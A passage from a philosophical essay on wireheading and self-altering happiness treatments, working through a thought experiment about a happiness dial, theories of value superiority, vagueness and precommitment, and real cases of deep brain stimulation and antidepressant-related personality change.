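In one way she is worse off than Quinn's man, because he can tell from his pain that he has gone too far, while at setting 1,000 she will have no wish to go back. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, the man can also try out any setting at the start of each week before the dial returns to where it was. A trial like that would help her even more than him, because she would come back with her old feelings and some memory of what setting 900 was like. Without one, she has to notice that she is becoming indifferent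 to her children while she is ceasing to care about it.

### Twenty steps

The mother might therefore keep going because she doesn't notice what she is losing, or because she notices and no longer minds. The second possibility is easier to see with figures. Suppose her dial has only twenty steps, all large enough to notice. Each raises her well-being by 10% and removes 5 percentage points of her connectedness with the woman who first sat down at the dial. If we set her original well-being at 1 and discount later well-being by connectedness, as McMahan and Hendrycks propose, her life after *n* steps is worth this much to the woman who started:

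(1 − 0.05n) × 1.1ⁿ

| Step | Well-being | Connectedness with the woman who started | Worth to the woman who started |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 0.75 | 1.21 |
| 9 | 2.36 | 0.55 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 0.50 | 1.30 |
| 15 | 4.18 | 0.25 | 1.04 |
| 16 | 4.59 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 6.73 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The woman who started would like to stop at step 9 or 10, which she values equally. She would rather stay as she is than go to step 16 or beyond. Step 20 is worth nothing to her, although whoever arrives there will be nearly seven times as well off.

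Each woman who comes after her instead compares her own life with the next step, which offers 10% more well-being and leaves her with 95% of her present character. Since 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045, she gains 4.5% by going on. The gain is the same at step 19 as at the first, so they all go on, and they end with a life that the woman who started considers worthless.

They disagree because they measure the same change against different characters. For the woman who started, going from step 9 to step 10 removes one eleventh of her remaining connectedness, which exactly cancels the 10% gain. The next step removes a tenth of what remains, and since 1.1 × 0.9 is 0.99, it isn't worth taking. But the woman who has reached step 10 has new traits in place of the old ones, such as a placid temper and a fondness for the clinic, and she counts these as part of who she is, so the next step still seems worth taking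 to her. The surgeon can lead her to the end only if he keeps replacing the traits he removes. If the treatment only erased traits, she would have half a character left at step 10, and she would choose to stop there because another 5 points would be a tenth of what she had left.

By her own figures, the woman who started should stop at step 9 or 10. But the day of the surgeon's offer has no special standing, except that she can decide then. She had already been through a long series of changes by that day, and by the same calculation her six-year-old self might have stopped growing up about halfway.

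The best stopping point also depends on how much each step raises well-being. If each step raised hers by 20% instead of 10%, the woman who started would do best to stop at step 14 or 15, with only 30% or 25% of her connectedness left. Even step 19, with a value of about 1.6, would be better for her than not starting. Only step 20 would still be worth nothing.

### What "no amount is enough" commits one to

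Some people will think this calculation is a mistake because no amount of happiness on the electrode could be as good for the mother as the life she has now. The philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz have shown that this claim has an unwelcome implication when a series of small steps connects the two lives.

In *Value Superiority* (2015), Arrhenius and Rabinowicz distinguish two ways in which one good can outrank another. A good is strongly superior to another if any amount of it, however small, is better than any amount of the other. It is weakly superior if some sufficient amount of it is better than any amount of the other. In their example, a week's holiday in Stockholm is neither strongly nor weakly superior to a week in Copenhagen, because enough extra days in Copenhagen will usually win over someone who prefers Stockholm. They take an example of weak superiority from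 Parfit, who claims that a hundred years of ecstasy would be better for him than an endless life containing no good things except muzak and potatoes.

A person who says that no amount of bliss is enough probably means something like weak superiority. A single day of the mother's present life may not outweigh centuries on the electrode, but fifty years of it would. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that if the first item in a finite series is weakly superior to the last, then some item in the series is weakly superior to the one right after it. For the twenty-step dial, the proof runs like this:

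1. Suppose that fifty years at setting 0 are better for her than any number of years at setting 20.
2. Now compare settings 0 and 1. If some number of years at setting 0 is better than any number at setting 1, we have found the break.
3. If not, then enough years at setting 1 are at least as good as the fifty years at setting 0. They must therefore also be better than any number of years at setting 20.
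4. Repeat the comparison with settings 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, and so on. If no break turns up earlier, it must come between 19 and 20.

The proof assumes that of any two lives, one is at least as good as the other, and that these rankings are transitive. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also suppose that more of any item in the series is always better than less.

So the opponent of the electrode has to say that there is a break between at least one pair of neighboring settings on the dial. If the break is between 12 and 13, then some number of years at 12, say a hundred, would be better than a million years at 13, even though a woman at 13 is 10% happier than at 12 and has nearly the same character. This is hard to believe about any particular pair of settings.

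Strong superiority, by contrast, can hold between the first and last goods in a sequence without holding between any two neighbours. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz give a deliberately artificial example in which one unit of each of three goods is worth 5, 3 and 2, and each further unit of the same good adds half as much as the one before. Any amount of the third good is worth less than 4, so a single unit of the first is better. But three units of the second are worth 5.25, more than one unit of the first, and three units of the third are worth 3.5, more than one unit of the second. There are still weak breaks between neighbours. For example, two units of the first good are worth 7.5, while any amount of the second is worth less than 6.

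The example works because each extra unit adds less and less. If no number of extra years at the higher settings is ever enough, each extra year must also add less and less. Bramble's view that purely repeated pleasure adds nothing could explain this for a wirehead whose bliss never varies, but not for the mother at setting 13, who still has good and bad days and still does new things.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz leave two ways to respond. One is to drop the claim of superiority and admit that enough bliss would outweigh the mother's present life. The other is to keep the claim but treat it as less dramatic than it sounded, since one good can be weakly superior to another that is only slightly different. They think the choice may depend on what is being compared. It is hard to believe in a break between two pleasures that differ slightly in intensity, but a break is perhaps easier to believe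 in if things like achievement and understanding make a life better apart from the pleasure they bring. A hedonist who says that no amount of electrode bliss is enough is therefore in a weaker position than someone who thinks love and judgement matter in themselves.

The discount formula also has a break, between steps 19 and 20. Enough happiness could justify going as far as step 19, but no amount could justify step 20, where her connectedness reaches zero. The limit therefore depends on the last twentieth of her old character, and nobody who recoils from the electrode would have thought to put it there.

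### A sharp limit that nobody can find

Another survey article, *Vagueness*, describes epistemicism as the theory that vagueness is mainly ignorance of where sharp boundaries lie. On this theory, one particular step on the dial would be the first that isn't worth taking, but the mother doesn't know which one.

If the whole journey from 0 to 1,000 is bad for her, and we can find its value by adding up the values of the steps, then at least one step must be bad, because a thousand harmless steps would add up to no harm. So if she detects no loss at any step, she has missed at least one.

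According to Tenenbaum and Raffman, the philosophers Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy suggest that Quinn's man could do better by trying the settings many times in different orders and describing his pain each time. He might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and the next 96% of the time. That gives him evidence of a difference he can't feel, which he should weigh against the money. The mother could keep a similar record of how she felt when her daughter rang.

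The best of Tenenbaum and Raffman's several objections concerns steps that each carry a risk of harm instead of a small amount of it. Suppose each session at the clinic has a 1% chance of destroying the mother's love for her children altogether, and otherwise leaves it untouched. After a hundred sessions, the chance that she still loves them is only 37%. But if she does still love them just as much, and the pleasure is the same each time, she faces the same choice at the hundredth session as at the first. The standard theory of rational choice then seems to imply that she should either never go or always go, whereas it looks quite sensible to go a few times and stop.

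They also think it would be strange if a sharp limit applied to choices made in isolation. In their example, Barry has back pain as bad as the pain at one of the self-torturer's later settings. Researchers offer him $100,000 to take a single injection that will make it imperceptibly worse, and they will make no further offers. Barry should surely take the money, even if the self-torturer ought to have stopped at that setting. If they are right, whether a step is a mistake depends partly on the series it belongs to.

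The mother can't use an unknown limit to decide where to stop, but in her case this may not matter much. Her original self would rate every step from 7 to 12 within about 3% of the best one. Missing the limit by a step or two would make little difference, and the danger is that she won't stop at all.

### A vague limit

On other theories of vagueness, there is no hidden boundary. Mahtani lists two of the most popular. According to supervaluationism, a statement is true if it is true on every reasonable way of making its words precise. However we make "too far" precise, some step will be the first that goes too far. So it is true that there is a first such step, though it isn't true of any particular step that it is the first. According to the degree theory, truth comes in degrees, and "this step is still all right" becomes slightly less true as the dial advances. Each small claim in the surgeon's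 argument is then almost true, but the shortfalls from full truth add up.

On either theory, the mother can answer the surgeon that she may refuse step 18 without pointing to a difference between steps 10 and 11. But neither theory settles what she should do in the middle of the dial, where going on is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. Plausibly, she may stop anywhere in that region.

Philosophers disagree about whether Quinn's puzzle is a sorites. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that if it is one, it gives us no reason to revise the theory of rational choice, because vague words cause the same trouble everywhere. Richard Chappell goes further in *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), arguing that our interest in avoiding pain is graded and not vague. On his view, every increase in pain is a little worse, and we can see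 that without a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable pain.

A mother's love for her children also seems to come in degrees, which makes the surgeon's offer easier to handle. She can ask at each step whether the extra happiness is worth the love she would lose, and at some point the answer will be no. This works only if she gives love the same weight throughout, and on the twenty-step dial she doesn't. None of the women she becomes along the way has intransitive preferences or makes a mistake about vague words, so solving the sorites paradox would not stop her.

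### Lives that are hard to compare

The middle of the dial may also be hard to judge because some options can't be ranked, even as equals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, but they don't seem equally good either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would make law the better choice, and usually it doesn't.

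Some philosophers conclude that such careers can't be compared. Ruth Chang denied this in her doctoral thesis, *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997). In *Hard Choices* (2017), she says the two options are "on a par", which means they can be compared even though neither is better and they are not equally good. Settings 6 and 12 might also be on a par. At 6 the mother keeps more of herself, and at 12 she is much happier.

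If they are on a par, she makes no mistake by stopping at either. Parity therefore allows a range of stopping points and gives no reason to prefer any of them. But a series of such choices can still leave her worse off. A lawyer could switch to the clarinet, which is on a par with her old job, and then switch to a slightly worse job as a lawyer, which is on a par with the clarinet. Each move looks permissible, but she ends up with a worse version of what she had. To avoid this, she has to remember what she gave up and take it into account when she next chooses.

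Denying that all lives can be compared doesn't remove the break on the dial either. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove a version of their result that requires only transitivity. If no number of years at setting 20 would be better than the mother's fifty years at setting 0, then there are two neighbouring settings, and some number of years at the lower one, such that no number of years at the higher one would be better. This is easier to accept, because the two could be on a par. But saying only that the years at setting 20 would not be better is also a weaker objection to the electrode, since it no longer implies that her present life is better.

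In her book *Choosing Well*, Chrisoula Andreou points out that people don't just compare options with one another but also place them in categories such as poor, good or great. She thinks a rational person avoids ending up in a lower category than she had to. This fits Quinn's man well. He may prefer each setting to the one before, but a life at setting 50 is fine and a life of agony is terrible, so he must stop before his life becomes terrible. Tenenbaum's *The Categorial and the Relational in Rational Choice* (2024) examines whether people can use such categories to decide where to stop when their preferences run in a circle. The mother has a further difficulty, because the boundaries of "good" are as vague as those of "heap", and by step 15 she may be sorting lives into categories by how pleasant they are.

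### Deciding in advance

Quinn himself answered that the man should choose a reasonable setting before he begins and keep to it, even though he will want to go one further when he gets there. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh suggests picking a number at random from the settings that are clearly safe. Unlike parity or a vague limit, a plan gives a definite place to stop. If he has chosen setting 25, he should stay there, but the plan doesn't show that 25 is better than 26.

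Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt even that. If he planned to stop at 25 and stops at 26 instead, he has more money and no more pain than he can tolerate, so it is hard to see what he did wrong. Michael Bratman, who writes about planning, would answer that if the man abandons his plan, he will probably go all the way to 1,000 and regret it, which is a reason to keep to it. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational person has no reason to expect this, because he can see that 1,000 is unacceptable and can stop before he gets there.

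In their own solution, they compare him to someone writing a book. On any afternoon she could read one more newspaper article and still finish the book, but if she always did so, she would never finish it. The pattern would be a mistake even though reading any single article would not. They conclude that her project requires her to write often enough and permits her to write at any particular moment, even if she would enjoy the newspaper more. Quinn's man likewise wants both a life fairly free of pain and some money. The first aim permits him to stop, and the second rules out stopping at once. Rationality requires only that he stop somewhere that serves both aims acceptably.

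Bratman's critics Tenenbaum and Raffman can trust Quinn's man to stop later because he will find the far end of the dial just as unacceptable at setting 500 as he did at the start. The mother, however, will mind it a little less at every step. Her wish to be a loving mother would permit her to stop, but the dial is taking that wish away. So Bratman's prediction that she will slide to the bottom seems right about her. Yet she will never feel the regret that was supposed to hold her to the plan, because at the bottom she will be delighted.

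If she wants to stop at step 10, she therefore can't rely on the woman at step 10 to do it. She could ask the surgeon to fit the dial with a lock that neither of them can remove. The woman with the thalamic electrode asked for something similar and soon changed her mind. At step 10 the mother could complain that the lock serves somebody she only half resembles. Her complaint would have some merit, but she would still have half of her old attachments, and she would soon lose those too if she unlocked the dial.

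She needs a reason, based on what she values now, for locking the dial somewhere around 10. She doesn't have to show that 10 is better than 9 or 11, just as a country can set the voting age at 18 without showing that people become fit to vote on that birthday. But because the reason has to come from her current values, a lock is risky for changes she can't yet judge well. A shy man who agreed to therapy only if it never made him bolder than he would approve of today might set the limit as low as asking a colleague to lunch.

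## What happens when patients face the choice?

Deep brain stimulators can already change a patient's mood, although a doctor usually controls the settings. A battery-powered device under the skin of the chest sends current to electrodes deep in the brain. Doctors adjust the voltage to relieve tremor, compulsions or depression, and occasionally find a setting that makes the patient happy.

### Three patients

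Damiaan Denys, a psychiatrist who pioneered the treatment for mental illness, described one such patient to a Dutch newspaper in 2007. She was a young woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder, which causes intrusive thoughts and an urge to repeat actions such as washing or checking. After the operation her compulsions were as bad as ever, but at one setting she suddenly felt very happy, and she asked him to leave it there. Denys told her his job was to rid her of her complaints, not to make her happy, and switched the device off. He admitted this might sound harsh, but said he didn't want doctors to be "in the business of trading happiness".

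A 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and generalised anxiety tried a wider range of settings. The science writer Lone Frank tells his story in Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, drawing on *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (2012), a paper by the neurologist Matthis Synofzik with Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins. Electrodes in the man's nucleus accumbens, a central part of the brain's reward system, had relieved his symptoms fairly well. When he came to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery, Synofzik took him through five settings and asked him to rate his feelings from 1 to 10.

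| Setting | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 3 volts | Roughly normal | Roughly normal |
| 4 volts | 10 | None |
| 5 volts | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts he broke into a huge smile and compared the feeling to being high on drugs. At 5 volts the ecstasy was almost out of control. He and Synofzik agreed on 3 volts, but the next day, before going home, he asked for a higher setting. He said he felt fine but needed to be a little happier in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, explaining that permanent rapture might be unhealthy and that moods need room to rise and fall so good events can still feel good. The man gave in, but he soon stopped coming for check-ups and his doctors never heard from him again.

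A Dutch patient faced a much worse choice. In *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), the psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues describe a 62-year-old man who had received a stimulator for advanced Parkinson's disease three years earlier. The stimulation let him move but also made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser didn't help. No setting controlled both the mania and the Parkinson's. When his doctors adjusted the stimulator so that his mood and judgement returned to normal, his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he couldn't leave his bed.

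The patient could live in a nursing home with a clear mind, or in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself reasonably well. His doctors asked him to choose while the stimulation was off, when they judged him competent to decide. He chose the ward, and they had him legally committed to it, as he wished.

The patient probably gave up his judgement so that he could move. As far as anyone knows, he wasn't choosing happiness. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer has suggested that he may have felt more authentic when stimulated, but *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* calls this speculative, because it rests on her interpretation and not on anything he said. His choice still shows that a competent person can put something else above keeping his character intact.

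### What a doctor may refuse

Denys appealed to the aims of medicine. Helen Mayberg, a neurologist who helped introduce deep brain stimulation for severe depression, holds a similar view. She told Frank that she brings patients "from minus 10 to 0" and that the rest is up to them. Schlaepfer disagrees with her because he thinks the central symptom of depression is the inability to feel pleasure, so a doctor who restores pleasure is treating the disease. Specialists therefore can't separate relieving suffering from providing happiness until they agree on what the illness is.

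The Dutch ethicist Maartje Schermer, who has examined Denys's decision in detail, doubts that the aims of medicine can settle it. If health means normal functioning, making the woman happy while her compulsions continued was not medicine. But some philosophers define health as the ability to achieve one's vital goals, and happiness could be one of hers. The World Health Organization defines health as complete physical, mental and social well-being, which might imply that she had already become healthier. Doctors also do many things that don't treat disease, such as cosmetic surgery.

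Schermer still thinks doctors may refuse such requests. Their skills are scarce, and other patients need them more. They have no special training in how people should live, and the public might trust them less if they began selling good moods. Doctors don't have to grant a request just because the patient is competent, and a surgeon has more freedom to refuse to reshape a nose than to refuse to remove an appendix.

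According to Nautilus, a stimulator costs about $20,000, and the operation and hospital care cost another $50,000 to $100,000. One advantage of the German man's 3-volt setting was that it would not drain his $5,000 battery too quickly.

These are all reasons for a doctor to refuse, but none shows that the patient would be worse off with the happier setting. Synofzik and his colleagues largely accept this distinction. They don't think it is necessarily wrong to use stimulation to make people happier, and object mainly that it is expensive and that nobody has shown it to be good for them. They also point out that patients don't decide how to calibrate a pacemaker. Frank replies that few people understand heart rhythms, whereas everyone is an expert on their own disposition. The German man could tell that 5 volts was too much, but he couldn't tell from one appointment how a month at 4 volts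 would affect his work, sleep or friendships.

### Was the happy patient better off?

Synofzik's warning about mood swings and Schermer's main doubt about Denys's patient are both about what is good for the patient, unlike the price of batteries. Schermer argues that happiness should have a reason as well as a cause, and the woman's circumstances gave her no new reason to be happy. However good she felt, her life had hardly improved if her compulsions still kept her from working or seeing friends.

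Schermer bases this on the philosopher Wayne Sumner's theory of well-being. Sumner thinks people's lives go well when they find them satisfying and judge them to be going well, provided they know the facts and judge by values that are their own. Schermer thinks a woman who knew where her mood came from would probably decide it added little to her life, and compares living with it to living an illusion.

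That comparison seems unfair. The woman knew about the electrode and presumably knew that she still had her compulsions, so she had no false beliefs about either. She apparently minded the compulsions less. The shy man goes to therapy partly to mind a colleague's frown less, and few people would say he was living an illusion if it worked.

Schermer allows that an informed patient might reasonably prefer artificial happiness to realistic misery, and that the happiness would then be good for her. Much depends on the alternative. With the device off, Denys's patient had her compulsions and no happiness. His decision is easier to defend if he could keep looking for a setting that relieved the compulsions than if no other setting would have helped her more.

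A hedonist would want to know whether the feeling would have lasted and what it would have led to. It might have been the start of mania, a known side effect of stimulation in Parkinson's patients, and mania can lead to debts like the Dutch patient's. So even a hedonist could have advised caution, at least until the doctors had watched her longer.

### Asking for more current

A request made under stimulation raises two doubts. The current may have damaged the patient's ability to weigh information, as it did with the Dutch patient, or it may have given her preferences that aren't really hers. Nothing in Denys's account suggests his patient couldn't understand her situation. On the second doubt, Schermer follows philosophers who hold that a new trait belongs to a person if she understands how she got it and identifies with it afterwards. Her approval beforehand would be reassuring, but Schermer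 doesn't require it.

This gives later approval a lot of weight. On this view, even the new preferences of the man who took Arneson's pill are his own. That may be right, but Harman's cases show that he could still have been unwise to take it. Schermer's standard is better suited to deciding whose wishes a doctor should respect than which change is good for someone.

The German man's request is harder to dismiss than that of Denys's patient because he made it at 3 volts, in a roughly normal mood, after he had already experienced 4. He may have been craving more current. Mayberg thinks that stimulating the reward system produces people who demand ever more of it, and she cites experts on addiction. But Schlaepfer says he has never seen even mild mania in the patients he stimulates in another part of that system. The German man asked for a little more and accepted the refusal, unlike the woman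 with the thalamic electrode, who tampered with her device.

### Tess and the paroxetine trial

Far more people take antidepressants than have electrodes in their brains. The psychiatrist Peter Kramer opened his 1993 book *Listening to Prozac* with a patient he calls Tess. She was the eldest of ten children of a passive mother and an alcoholic father, and grew up in the poorest public housing project in her city. Despite an abusive childhood, she had achieved remarkable things, but she became clinically depressed in her early thirties. According to The New York Review of Books, Kramer first prescribed an older antidepressant, Tofranil, and she recovered.

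Tess then became the first patient Kramer gave Prozac, and she loved how it changed her. According to the Los Angeles Times (1993), after he weaned her off it, she demanded to go back on and told him, "I am not myself." In PBS's *Extended Interview Peter D. Kramer*, he says this was typical of the early stories that troubled him. Patients recovered, stopped the drug and later came back. Their original problem had not returned, but they missed a state he called "better than well".

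Tess's remark is awkward for anyone who wants to protect a person's existing character, because the self she missed was the one she had acquired on Prozac. But she is only one patient, and her story comes from Kramer, a doctor who was impressed by the drug. The New York reviewer thought Kramer's wish to help people had overwhelmed his objectivity.

A controlled trial gave him some support sixteen years later. Depressed people tend to describe themselves as anxious and withdrawn, so an antidepressant that only lifts their mood might also change their answers on a personality questionnaire. In *Personality change during depression treatment* (2009), Tony Tang and colleagues tested whether improved mood explained the apparent change in personality. They randomly assigned patients with moderate to severe depression to paroxetine, a drug of the same class as Prozac (120 patients), a placebo (60)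 or cognitive therapy (60). They measured neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and upset, and extraversion, the tendency to be outgoing and cheerful.

The placebo group's depression improved by 1.2 standard deviations, but their neuroticism fell by only 0.18 and extraversion rose by only 0.08. When Tang and colleagues compared patients whose depression had improved equally, those on paroxetine reported 6.8 times as much change in neuroticism as those on placebo, and 3.5 times as much in extraversion. Paroxetine's advantage over placebo in treating depression was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for the change in either trait. Among patients who responded to the drug, those whose neuroticism fell further were less likely to relapse.

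Kramer said he felt "vindicated", according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Listening to Prozac’ author feels ‘vindicated’ by new antidepressant study* (2009). Patients who responded to the drug changed about twice as much in neuroticism as most adults do in a lifetime, the Los Angeles Times' *Antidepressants linked to major personality changes* reports. But the psychologist Brent Roberts warned in the same article against basing policy on one study. NIMH's *Effects on Personality May Be Mechanism of Antidepressant Effectiveness* mentions another possible explanation, that the drug acts on a third factor behind both personality and depression.

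Later evidence is mixed:

- *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits* reports a randomised trial of a similar drug in healthy people with a depressed parent, sibling or child. It found no major direct effect on neuroticism, but none of the participants had high neuroticism to begin with, so there was less to reduce.
- In *Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment*, depressed patients on escitalopram became less neurotic and impulsive and more agreeable and open within six weeks. Patients who had psilocybin therapy also became less introverted. But no group took only a placebo, so some of these changes may simply reflect recovery.
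- *Specific Pharmacological Effects of Paroxetine Comprise Psychological but Not Somatic Symptoms* probably draws on Tang's patients, so it can't count as an independent confirmation. It does note that neuroticism overlaps with the psychological symptoms of depression, which makes it harder to say that the drug changed one and not the other.

In Psychiatry at the Margins' *30 Years of Listening to Prozac*, Kramer still thinks that antidepressants affect temperament, and he may well be right. But a woman can become calmer and more outgoing without changing her values or caring less about her husband. Measuring the two traits that Tang's team focused on would not show whether a drug had blunted her feeling for her family, as the depressed woman's relatives feared.

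### Do the electrodes change people?

Philosophers have worried even more about electrodes. In one case, a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder, known as Mr B, became devoted to Johnny Cash's late songs when his brain stimulator was on, and felt more confident when he listened to them. He lost both the enthusiasm and the confidence when the device was off.

Frédéric Gilbert and two colleagues argued in 2018 that philosophers had relied too heavily on stories like this. Their review found significant evidence of a link between stimulation and changes in personality or the self in only 12.5% of the first-hand studies. The eight studies that had examined this link had no control groups. Patients might also have changed for indirect reasons. Someone who has been disabled for years may struggle with ordinary social life once he can move again, or his tremor may have hidden psychiatric symptoms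 he already had.

Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, agree that such changes seem to be relatively rare and that researchers need better figures. But they doubt that the experiments Gilbert wants could separate the direct effects of stimulation from the indirect ones. If a patient's tremor and his new impulsiveness both change whenever his doctors turn the stimulation on or off, either the current or the relief from tremor may have caused the impulsiveness. To tell which, researchers would need a second group who had improved just as much by some other means. Tang's team could make such a comparison because many depressed people improve on a placebo. But people usually get electrodes only after everything else has failed, so a comparable group hardly exists.

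Pugh and colleagues think that whether a change is good or bad matters more than how it came about. This seems right for the patient's own choice. A man deciding whether to keep his stimulator on needs to know that he will be more impulsive, but the mechanism responsible makes little difference to him.

Sanneke de Haan interviewed patients who had stimulators for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Some felt that the treatment had made them more themselves, others disliked particular new habits, and one described a more general change in behaviour. Their basic values seemed to survive, even when some of what they now did felt alien to them. If that is typical, present treatments preserve most of what the surgeon's electrode would destroy.

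*Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* (Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues, 2025) describes less welcome changes reported by Parkinson's patients. Typically about four years after treatment began, 17 patients with stimulators and their close relatives said whether each of 44 characteristics had increased, decreased or stayed the same in the patient. Twelve of the patients thought they had become less extraverted, and 14 of the relatives thought the patient had become more neurotic. Patients and relatives disagreed most about agreeableness. Eight patients thought they had become kinder and more trusting, while several relatives thought the opposite.

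The electrodes may not have caused all of these changes, since the study had no untreated group and Parkinson's disease can itself affect personality. Fifteen patients who received medication through a pump instead also reported changes, most often that they had become less conscientious. The scoring recorded the direction of each change but not its size, so a slight loss of sociability counted the same as complete withdrawal. Still, the disagreement between patients and relatives is a reason not to rely on the patient's approval alone, because someone who has become harder to live with may not notice.

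Another study from 2025, *Triple perspective*, reports more positive results for the first six months. Patients, carers and neurologists put the physical improvement from stimulation at over 75% and the psychological improvement at around 60%. Neither study describes anything like wireheading. Most of these patients wanted to move more easily, and any change in their character was a side effect.

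### Three tests, four patients

Three of the proposed tests, the connectedness discount, endorsement before and after the change, and protected traits, give different verdicts on these patients.

| Patient | Connectedness discount | Endorsement before and after | Protected traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tess on Prozac | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Denys's patient at the happy setting | Accept | Unclear | Probably accept |
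| The German man at 4 volts | Probably accept | Probably accept | Doubtful |
| The Dutch man with stimulation | Depends on how bad it is to be bedridden | Refuse, unless prior approval is enough | Refuse |

Tess is the easy case. As far as we know, she lost nothing she valued, and she asked for Prozac again after she had stopped taking it, so her approval didn't depend on its effects. Denys's patient also seems to have kept her memories, values and judgement, so her happiness should count almost in full. But she had agreed to an operation for her compulsions, and nobody had asked her beforehand whether she would want to be happy and still have them.

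The tests give different results for the German man. Suppose his ratings are a rough measure of well-being, and he rated his mood 5 at 3 volts. Moving to 4 volts would double that to 10, so on the discount he should accept if he keeps more than half of his connectedness, which seems likely. He wanted the change beforehand and would probably have been pleased with it. But someone whose happiness is already 10 out of 10 has no room to feel better when his sister visits. Synofzik's concern was essentially about a protected trait. It would be decisive if 4 volts held the man at 10 whatever happened, and much weaker if his mood still rose and fell, but nobody found out whether it did.

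For the Dutch patient, the result of the discount depends on how he valued his two options. If life in bed was worth 1 to him and life on the ward 4, he should choose the ward provided that he kept more than a quarter of his connectedness. Under the other two tests he should refuse, because mania would take away his judgement and so his ability to approve. Yet his choice doesn't seem foolish. His case, like that of the man with dementia who needs a sedative, shows that keeping one's judgement can be worse than losing it. To allow his choice, the two tests need an exception for people whose alternative is terrible.

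### Switching back

These treatments are largely reversible, unlike the surgeon's electrode. Patients with stimulators can often try a setting and then return to their old feelings, at least within a few hours, which the mother in the dial case could not do. One of Gilbert's patients said of a time when she hadn't felt like herself that she knew her doctors had turned the current up that day, "so I knew it was fixable."

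Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, propose using this to find out what patients want. If a patient seems unable to make a medical decision, doctors should try switching the stimulator on or off, as happened with the Dutch patient. If she can decide, they should offer to ask her twice, once with it on and once with it off. Their invented example is Ruth, who has bowel cancer and a stimulator that relieves her Parkinson's disease but lowers her mood. With the stimulator on, she prefers a simple operation that will make her more comfortable but leave the cancer in place. With it off, she feels able to face a harder operation that might remove the cancer.

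When the answers differ, Meier and D’Sa suggest five ways to proceed:

- Follow the answer she gives in her usual state.
- Follow her latest answer.
- Follow her earliest answer.
- Record her reasons in one state and show them to her in the other.
- Change the options until she makes the same choice in both.

The first three give a definite answer, but they don't show that the Ruth whose preference prevails is the better judge. Applied to wireheading, the first would lead to choosing the electrode as soon as the wirehead had spent most of her time on it. Comparing reasons is more promising, but the current must be either on or off while she compares them, so she has no neutral position from which to decide. The fifth avoids the conflict where possible. For example, a setting of 3.5 volts might have satisfied both the German man and Synofzik.

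The effects of stimulation are also not fully reversible. Electrodes scar brain tissue, and years of current may cause changes that persist after it stops. A patient whose stimulator has been switched on and off also remembers what stimulation was like, so she doesn't fully return to her original state. Switching off a stimulator to consult the patient is riskier when the device treats psychiatric illness. A depressed woman might fall into extreme distress, and her answer might reflect only the hopelessness that the treatment had relieved.

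Pugh and colleagues point out that a pill wears off, so a patient decides every day whether to take another, whereas a stimulator keeps running until someone stops it. A wirehead would therefore need something like the mother's lock, with another person turning the current down on a date the wirehead had agreed to in advance.

Synofzik could have offered something similar. The German man might have gone home at 4 volts for two weeks, with someone watching for signs of mania, and then returned to 3 volts to judge how it had gone. He could have considered his sleep, his spending and how he had treated people, as well as how good he had felt. The Dutch patient's doctors could likewise have switched off his stimulator from time to time to ask whether he still wanted to live on the ward. He would have had to answer from his bed with the stimulator off, but he would have had the chance to change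 his mind.
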